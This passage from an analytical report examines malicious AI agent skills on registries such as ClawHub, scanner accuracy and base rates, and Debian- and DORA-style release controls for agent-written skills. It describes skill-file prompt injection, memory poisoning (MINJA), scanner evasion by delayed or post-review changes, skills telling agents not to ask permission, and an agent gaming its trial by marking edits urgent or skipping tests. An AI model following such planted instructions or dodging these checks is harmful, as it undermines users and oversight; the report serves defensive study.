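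The figure of 157 is best read as a minimum. It leaves out private repositories, company libraries and skills that people pass to each other directly. It may also miss malicious skills among the 94,093 that matched no pattern, because the researchers ran only a random sample of about 150 of them. The largest uncertainty concerns the 4,130 skills that the researchers found suspicious but couldn't confirm as malicious. They re-examined 413 of these and concluded that 93% contained triggers that hadn't fired within 60 seconds. In an appendix, they call these skills "dormant malware". If that label is right and holds for the rest, about 4% of all the skills were malicious, not 0.16%. But they also describe most of the skills that failed the final review as harmless tools, such as programs for security testing.

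Malicious skills can do serious damage even if they are rare. Chalef and colleagues report that attacks on leading models succeeded up to 80% of the time in *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark of harmful instructions placed in skill files.

### What ClawHub checks

ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, had a much higher rate of malicious skills early on. The security company Koi Research audited 2,857 of its skills and found 341 malicious ones, a count it later raised to 824 as the registry grew. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation, repeat these figures in *ClawHub Security Signals*, so people on the registry's side acknowledge the attacks. In *Technical Report* (2026), the security company Snyk describes 76 cases on ClawHub that its researchers confirmed by hand. They counted republished copies separately and didn't have time to review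 every skill their scanner had flagged.

Registries began scanning skills automatically after such reports, according to Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*. By March 2026, ClawHub was using a language model and VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus programs. By the end of May, it had a more elaborate process before publication, which Koc and colleagues describe:

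1. Static analysis searches the skill's text and code for patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords.
2. VirusTotal compares the files with known malware.
3. SkillSpector, the NVIDIA program that Hermes can also use, assesses the skill's instructions and the powers it asks for.
4. ClawScan, a review by a language model, combines these results with information about the skill's origin and moderation history. It rates the skill "clean", "suspicious" or "malicious".

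A "suspicious" rating means users should review the skill before trusting it, while "malicious" skills go through ClawHub's takedown process. On 31 May, ClawScan rated 61.9% of 67,453 skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. ClawHub had proposed signing skills but hadn't yet done so.

Static analysis can find a command that deletes files but can't show whether the skill should delete them. Neither static analysis nor ClawScan runs the skill, according to *OpenClaw Docs*, ClawHub's scan page for one skill. A copy of that page from May lists the static analysis as still pending, so ClawHub apparently showed some skills to the public before every check had finished.

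The first automatic scans missed many malicious skills. *MalSkills* (March 2026) ran a new detector on about 150,000 public skills. It flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Of these, 262 were previously unreported skills on ClawHub and two other registries that already had security checks.

Outsiders now have less material for this kind of work. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible during the study and that ClawHub stopped showing users' comments. Few users had been commenting anyway, and in June 78% of skills had neither a comment nor a star.

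### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Applied to the registry study's 98,380 skills, it would give these results:

```
Correct alarms:          0.95 × 157     ≈ 149
False alarms:            0.05 × 98,223  ≈ 4,911
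Share that are correct:  149 / 5,060    ≈ 3%
```

A reviewer would have to check about 34 alarms to find one malicious skill. At ten minutes per alarm, checking the full list of alarms would take more than 800 hours.

Even if the scanner caught all 157 malicious skills, the share of correct alarms would still be about 3%. But if it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless skills, it would raise about 98 false alarms, and 60% of all its alarms would be correct. The share also depends on how common malicious skills are. If 4% of skills were actually malicious, about 45% of the original scanner's alarms would be correct.

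A pass from this scanner would be more informative than an alarm. It would clear about 93,300 skills, including eight malicious ones, so a skill's chance of being malicious would fall from one in 627 before the scan to about one in 12,000 after a pass. These odds apply only to the kinds of malicious behavior the scanner can detect.

### How real scanners perform

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They found 703 of the malicious skills on public registries and generated most of the others with a language model, keeping only those whose malicious behavior they could confirm in test runs. The last column below applies the measured rates to the registry study's 98,380 skills, of which 157 were malicious.

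| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Correct alarms at the registry's rate |
| - | - | - | - |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules and model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules and model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, model | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan, rules | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
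| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |

The scanners that caught most of the malicious skills also flagged many harmless ones. Guo and colleagues explain that installing a program or asking for a password can be a normal step in one skill and an attack in another, so a scanner has to check whether the step fits the skill's purpose. In the registry study, Liu and colleagues estimated that at most 1.1% of the alarms from Cisco's rules would be correct, even if the rules caught every malicious skill.

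VirusTotal's result looks better than it should. Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from ClawHub's most downloaded, all of which had passed the registry's screening. That screening included VirusTotal, so many skills that would have triggered its false alarms were probably missing from the test. Across ClawHub as a whole, VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills. ClawScan rated only 150 of these (2.9%) malicious, about the same share as in the illustrative example, although it rated another 3,228 suspicious.

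VirusTotal's detection rate also depended heavily on which malicious skills it was tested on. It caught 87.9% of the 703 from public registries but only 21.6% of the full set. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703, and most delivered malware in much the same way, so a scanner that recognized this pattern scored well. VirusTotal caught only three of the 33 registry skills that stole passwords or keys.

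Most scanners caught a smaller share of attacks written entirely as instructions than of attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard's detection rate was 99.2% for code and 74.8% for instructions, while the rate for Cisco's rules fell from 46.9% to 18.7%. Sentry's combined scanner still caught 97.6% of the instruction attacks. An attacker can also try to avoid detection by making harmful behavior look like ordinary work, delaying it until after the test, or changing the skill once it has passed. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that outsiders could have taken over and used to replace 121 skills that registries still listed.

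Combining scanners doesn't solve the problem either. At least one of ClawHub's three scanners flagged 52.8% of all skills, so blocking every flagged skill would shut down half the registry. All three flagged only 0.7%. Blocking only the skills that all three flagged would let through at least 192 of the 206 that ClawScan rated malicious, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them. Koc and colleagues see this disagreement as a natural result of the scanners' different jobs, since SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive powers, not known malware. These comparisons use ClawScan's verdicts, which partly depend on the same scanners. People have confirmed some of the malicious skills, but Koc and colleagues didn't release those labels with the data.

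Xiong and Zhang had two people with experience in software security label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scan results. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that called for human review, whether or not it was malicious. ClawHub's model-based scanner caught 61% of these skills, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. The reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

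In this test, 51% to 75% of alarms were justified, depending on the scanner. The share is much higher than in the base-rate example because about 39% of the skills needed review, a figure implied by the published rates. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an older archive, so the figures may not hold for the whole registry.

Knowing where a skill comes from may help reviewers dismiss false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues checked 2,887 flagged pairs of a skill and its GitHub repository to see whether the skill fitted the project around it, and only 15 still looked suspicious. This suggests that human reviewers could start with the skills that still look suspicious after such a check, although the others aren't proven safe, because an attacker can build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

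### Applying the results to a company's own agents

No published study seems to have counted malicious instructions, wrong procedures or private data in skills that companies' agents write for internal use. The comparison with public registries is therefore based mostly on reasoning.

Malicious skills are probably rarer in a company's library, because strangers can't publish to it directly. But strangers may still be able to influence an agent that reads their messages or web pages. Chalef and colleagues cite MINJA, an attack in which someone who could only send an agent messages got it to save malicious records in its memory. This risk makes agent-written skills worth scanning, even if nearly all of the alarms are false.

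A smaller library also makes false alarms easier to handle. The illustrative scanner would wrongly flag about 20 of a company's 400 skills, which somebody could check in an afternoon. Sentry's combined scanner, at its measured rate, would flag about 94. There is more to check if agents revise their skills often and each revision is rescanned. Blocking flagged skills, as Claude does with those that fail its scan, would then mostly delay harmless ones. Advisory results, such as those Hermes can show before an installation, avoid that delay but only help if someone reads them.

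Many of these alarms would have the same cause. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a public library for research agents, reports that scanners repeatedly flagged skills that read their own access key and then contacted the service it belonged to. Such skills are supposed to do this, but it resembles theft. Most company skills that connect to an internal service would probably trigger the same rule. The maintainers recorded the false alarm so that others could recognize it. But another rule for data theft had led them to a real problem, which they fixed, so a company that turns off every noisy rule could miss a similar one.

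Wrong procedures are probably much more common in skills than malicious code, because an agent can save a wrong procedure without an attacker being involved. Scans for malicious code don't check for wrong procedures, so the billing skill could pass all of ClawHub's checks with step 3 intact. A clean result might do harm if a reviewer took it as approval of the procedure.

*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA on instructions that weaken human oversight, such as telling an agent not to ask for permission. Together, the scanners caught about half of these instructions, but only 28% of their alarms were correct. Depending on the configuration, 13% to 29% of the alarms were for instructions that strengthened oversight.

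When the researchers gave the same model their definition of weakened oversight, instead of asking whether the skill was malicious, it scored 0.65 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The best scanner configuration scored only 0.36. The comparison somewhat favors the researchers' approach, because they used the same definition to label the correct answers. Still, a company could have a model check each skill against the company's rules, such as "every release must pass the integration tests". That might catch step 3, but only if someone had written the rule down.

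Private data may also be more common in agent-written skills, because an agent works from the records of a real job. Careless copying already happens in public skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found at least a dozen passwords and keys that still worked, and Koc and colleagues removed 387 values that looked like secrets before releasing their data. Scanners can recognize many keys by their format, but customer names and internal account numbers usually have no distinctive format.

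## Waiting periods and approval boards in software release

Security scans examine a skill's files, so they miss faults that appear only when somebody uses it. Software projects have long had the same problem with new versions. Some let willing users try a version for a while before everyone else gets it, and some require approval from people outside the team that wrote it. Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, publishes detailed rules for its waiting periods, and surveys of software teams provide evidence about outside approval.

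### How Debian moves packages without individual approval

Debian distributes programs as packages. New versions go first into a collection called "unstable" and then into "testing", which later becomes the next stable release. According to the Debian Handbook, project members inspect a package when its maintainer first uploads it. After that, users who would rather have new software than avoid serious bugs install it from unstable and report problems.

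A program called britney decides when a version moves to testing. The release policy that Debian wrote for its 2025 release, named trixie, lists the standard rules:

- The version must spend 2, 5 or 10 days in unstable, depending on whether the upload has high, medium or low urgency.
- It must not introduce a release-critical bug, which is one rated serious, grave or critical.
- It must not cause automatic tests to fail that passed before. Passing tests shorten the wait.
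- It must not introduce a fault in installing or removing the package.
- Debian's own build servers must have compiled it.
- The release team doesn't review it.

In May 2026, Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that Britney now also blocks new packages that are not reproducible and existing packages that stop being reproducible. A package is reproducible if rebuilding it from the source code gives the same package. Gevers added in a reply to the announcement that maintainers can request exceptions.

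A developer, smcv (2025), recalled on a Debian mailing list that passing tests usually cut the wait for medium-urgency packages from five days to two. Superficial tests don't shorten the wait. *Template configuration file for britney*, hosted by Lubuntu, similarly stops test bonuses from reducing a wait below two days. A company could apply the rule about superficial tests to skills by shortening the trial only if the tests check the procedure itself, not merely that SKILL.md opens.

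Debian's *Solutions to common policy decisions* explains that Britney requests the tests of the candidate and of every package that depends on it. This resembles Anthropic's advice to rerun the queries of existing skills when adding a new one, except that Debian does it automatically. An unfinished test blocks the move, according to a mailing-list reply from Debian (2023).

Britney blocks only regressions, which are faults that the version in testing doesn't already have. Suppose the team's billing skill already skips the integration tests, and an agent proposes a version that corrects the job queue but still skips them. Britney's rule would admit the new version because it is no worse than the old one. This lets useful corrections through, but the old fault can remain through any number of updates.

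People affect the outcome mainly by objecting. Debian (2018) explained on a mailing list that filing one release-critical bug against the version in unstable is enough to stop it from migrating. Debian's *A short introduction to migrations* describes a package that passes britney's checks but is then blocked because somebody files a bug before it moves. A developer later finds that the version in testing has the same bug, so britney lets the package through. The result can change because britney checks the current evidence on every run.

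Release team members can also override the rules. For example, one member set a four-day wait for signed Linux kernel packages on 22 November 2026, according to Debian's file of such overrides. The team therefore handles exceptions and leaves ordinary updates to the program.

### Stricter rules before a release

Debian tightens these rules as a stable release approaches. For trixie, the requirements depended on whether a package had substantial tests and whether it was "key", a status that exempts it from automatic removal.

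| Starting date in 2025 | Key packages, and any package without substantial tests | Other packages with substantial tests |
| - | - | - |
| Before 15 April | 2, 5 or 10 days, or less if tests pass | 2, 5 or 10 days, or less if tests pass |
| 15 April | 10 days | 10 days |
| 15 May | The release team reviews each change | 20 days |
| 27 July | The release team reviews each change | The release team reviews each change |

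From 15 May to 27 July, less important packages didn't need a reviewer's approval if they had good tests and had waited a long time. A company could make a similar distinction by automatically admitting a well-tested skill that formats meeting notes, but sending any skill that changes the billing database to an engineer for review.

Debian uses the longer wait to give people a better chance of finding regressions before they reach testing. The policy gives no count of the defects found this way. Ubuntu derived its process from Debian's but has no fixed delay and doesn't consider release-critical bugs, according to the Ubuntu Wiki. A project can evidently run automatic promotion without a waiting period, though this doesn't show whether Debian's or Ubuntu's process lets through more defects.

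Waiting also delays repairs. According to the Debian Wiki's *Current Issues Affecting Testing*, security fixes take at least two days to reach testing, and sometimes longer if they depend on a larger set of changes. The urgency levels shorten this delay for important fixes. A company that adopted them for skills would need a person or a fixed rule to set the urgency, because an agent could otherwise shorten the trial of its own edit by marking it urgent.

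### How many uses a trial needs

A waiting period helps only if people use the new version during it and notice what goes wrong. Suppose a defect appears in a share q of uses, and somebody notices it with probability v when it appears. One use then reveals the defect with probability qv and misses it with probability 1 − qv. If the uses are independent, the chance that n uses all miss it is (1 − qv)ⁿ, so:

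```
Chance of catching the defect = 1 − (1 − qv)ⁿ
```

The figures below are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real skills.

| Share of uses with the defect (q) | Chance of noticing it (v) | Caught in 4 uses | Caught in 40 uses | Uses needed for a 95% chance |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 64% | 119 |
| 5% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 598 |
| 100% | 50% | 94% | Over 99% | 5 |
| 100% | 5% | 19% | 87% | 59 |

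If agents use a skill four times a day, a ten-day trial gives 40 uses and a 64% chance of catching the defect in the first row. If they use it only four times in the whole period, the chance is 10%. A candidate that waits in a queue where no agent can load it gets no uses, so nobody learns anything about how it works. Zep's probation avoids this problem by counting recorded uses instead of days.

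The last row is closest to the billing skill, whose fault occurs in every release but is easy to miss. The formula uses q and v only as a product, so a team can make up for infrequent use by improving the chance of noticing a fault, for example with an automatic report of skipped tests.

The formula overestimates the chance of catching a defect if the same person handles every use. Suppose half of a company's engineers would notice the defect whenever it appeared and the other half never would. The average v is still 50%, but if one randomly chosen engineer handles all 40 uses, the chance of catching the defect falls from 64% to 44%. A trial therefore gives better evidence if several people take part, as happens in unstable.

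### What the wait has to save

Suppose also that a candidate has a 10% chance of containing the defect from the first row, and that the defect would waste 40 staff hours if it reached the whole team. The expected loss without a trial is 4 hours. A trial with 40 uses catches the defect 64% of the time, so it saves about 2.5 hours on average.

The trial also costs something. If somebody spends half an hour reviewing the results, and each day without the skill costs colleagues 0.2 hours, a ten-day trial costs 0.5 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.5 hours. It just about breaks even. Small changes in these invented figures change the answer:

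| Case | Hours saved on average | Hours spent |
| - | - | - |
| 40 uses in ten days | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 uses in ten days | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 40 uses in one day | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 40 uses in ten days, and each day's delay costs 1 hour | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 uses in ten days, and the defect would cost 400 hours | 3.9 | 2.5 |

A useful trial of a frequently used skill can be finished in a day, so holding the skill for another nine days delays its release without any benefit. For a rarely used skill, a trial is worth the delay only if a mistake would be very harmful. Even then, the trial will probably miss the defect, so prepared test cases would be a better choice.

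The calculation also assumes that a defect does no harm during the trial. This is reasonable for a skill that drafts reports, but a defect in a skill that pays refunds can lose money before the trial ends.

### Approval boards and delivery performance

Many companies require a change advisory board or a senior manager to approve significant software changes. DORA, a research program now at Google Cloud, has surveyed software professionals about this practice. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), an earlier survey in the same series, drew more than 9,200 responses. Continuous Delivery's *the 2014 state of devops report is here* (2014), written by one of the report's authors, states that compared with peer review, external approval significantly slowed delivery and did almost nothing for stability.

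DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* examined external approval again with almost 1,000 respondents. DORA grouped them by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. Respondents whose organizations required formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group.

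The 2.6 ratio compares respondents' likelihood of being in the lowest group. It doesn't show that external approval causes 2.6 times as many failures. The lowest group contained 12% of respondents, or about 120 people. If half of all respondents had formal external approval, a ratio of 2.6 would put about 17% of them in the lowest group, compared with about 7% of the others.

DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for an indirect effect, in which more approvals slow delivery, so teams release larger batches less often, and those batches are more likely to fail. The same could happen with skills. If a review takes two weeks, an engineer may save up ten edits and submit them together. The reviewer then has more to read, and if the new version fails, the team has ten possible causes to check.

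One sentence in the 2019 report appears to contradict these findings. According to it, earlier research found a negative correlation between heavyweight approval and failure rates, which would mean fewer failures under heavier approval. This is probably a slip, because the next paragraph cites the same study as also finding no such benefit. A passage from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, also reports no correlation with failure rates.

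These findings are all correlations. DORA surveyed people at one point in time and recruited them through mailing lists, social media and their contacts, so the sample probably favors teams that already know its recommended practices. DORA also notes that organizations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so poor performance may lead to approval boards as well as result from them. Companies may also use boards for their most dangerous changes, which could hide a real reduction in failures.

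*Accelerate* calls external approval worse than having no approval process at all, which goes further than this evidence allows. A safer conclusion is that companies shouldn't assume an external board prevents failures and have good reason to expect delays. The surveys also covered software changes in general, not agent-written skills.

### A second person who knows the work

DORA objects to approval from outside the team, but not to approval by a second person. It agrees that no one person should control a change from start to finish, a principle called segregation of duties. Rules such as those for payment card security and American federal agencies often require it. A separate approver makes fraud harder and may catch a mistake the author missed.

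DORA's *streamlining change approval* recommends that colleagues review each change during development, that the team's software record the approval, and that automated tests look for faults. People far from the work may not understand what a change will do. DORA would have approval boards coordinate teams, improve the process and decide important business questions instead of approving individual changes.

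With the illustrative figures above, a half-hour review by an available teammate saves at least as much time as it takes if it catches at least one defect in eight (0.5 ÷ 4 hours). If a board spends the same half hour but the skill first waits ten days in its queue, the board has to catch at least five in eight to make up for the review and the delay. The board therefore needs a higher success rate, but is less likely to achieve it because its members know less about the work.

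It isn't obvious who counts as the author of an agent-written skill. In Hermes, the user whose agent wrote a change can approve it. That user didn't write the text, so their approval adds a second view. But if tests timed out because the test server was down, for example, the user may have watched it happen and reached the same wrong conclusion as the agent. A colleague who wasn't there is more likely to ask whether the server was down.

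DORA also warns against treating every change the same way. A spelling correction in a skill needs less attention than a new database command, and reviewers who must give both the same review have less time for the command. A company can check whether its process is working by recording how long submissions wait and what share need approval from outside the team. Telling authors exactly how approval works may help too. In the 2019 survey, respondents with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest group, although this is also a correlation.

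### How skills differ from packages

A Debian package installs the same program on every computer of the same type, but a skill's effect varies with the task and with the model interpreting its instructions. Forty good releases with one model are therefore weaker evidence that the skill will work with another, and 40 good billing releases are little evidence that it will work for the company website. Even the same model may follow a skill differently on two occasions, so no equivalent of Debian's reproducibility rule can guarantee what an agent will do.

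When a package changes, Debian tests every package that depends on it. A company could apply the same practice to skills as a partial remedy. Every skill depends on the model that uses it, so the company would run all its skills' tests before switching to a new model. If an outside supplier updates the model without notice, however, the company may not be able to test first.

A faulty skill can also be harder to notice than a faulty package. Users notice when a package won't install or a program crashes, and they can report it. But if a skill leads an agent to skip the integration tests, the release finishes sooner and appears to have worked. If the fault surfaces weeks later, the user may not know which skill the agent followed, or that it followed one at all. A Debian-style objection period would then end without objections, and the team could mistake that for evidence that the skill was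 sound. For such a period to be useful, the company would have to record which version of a skill each agent used, check the results independently, and give users an easy way to block a version they distrust.
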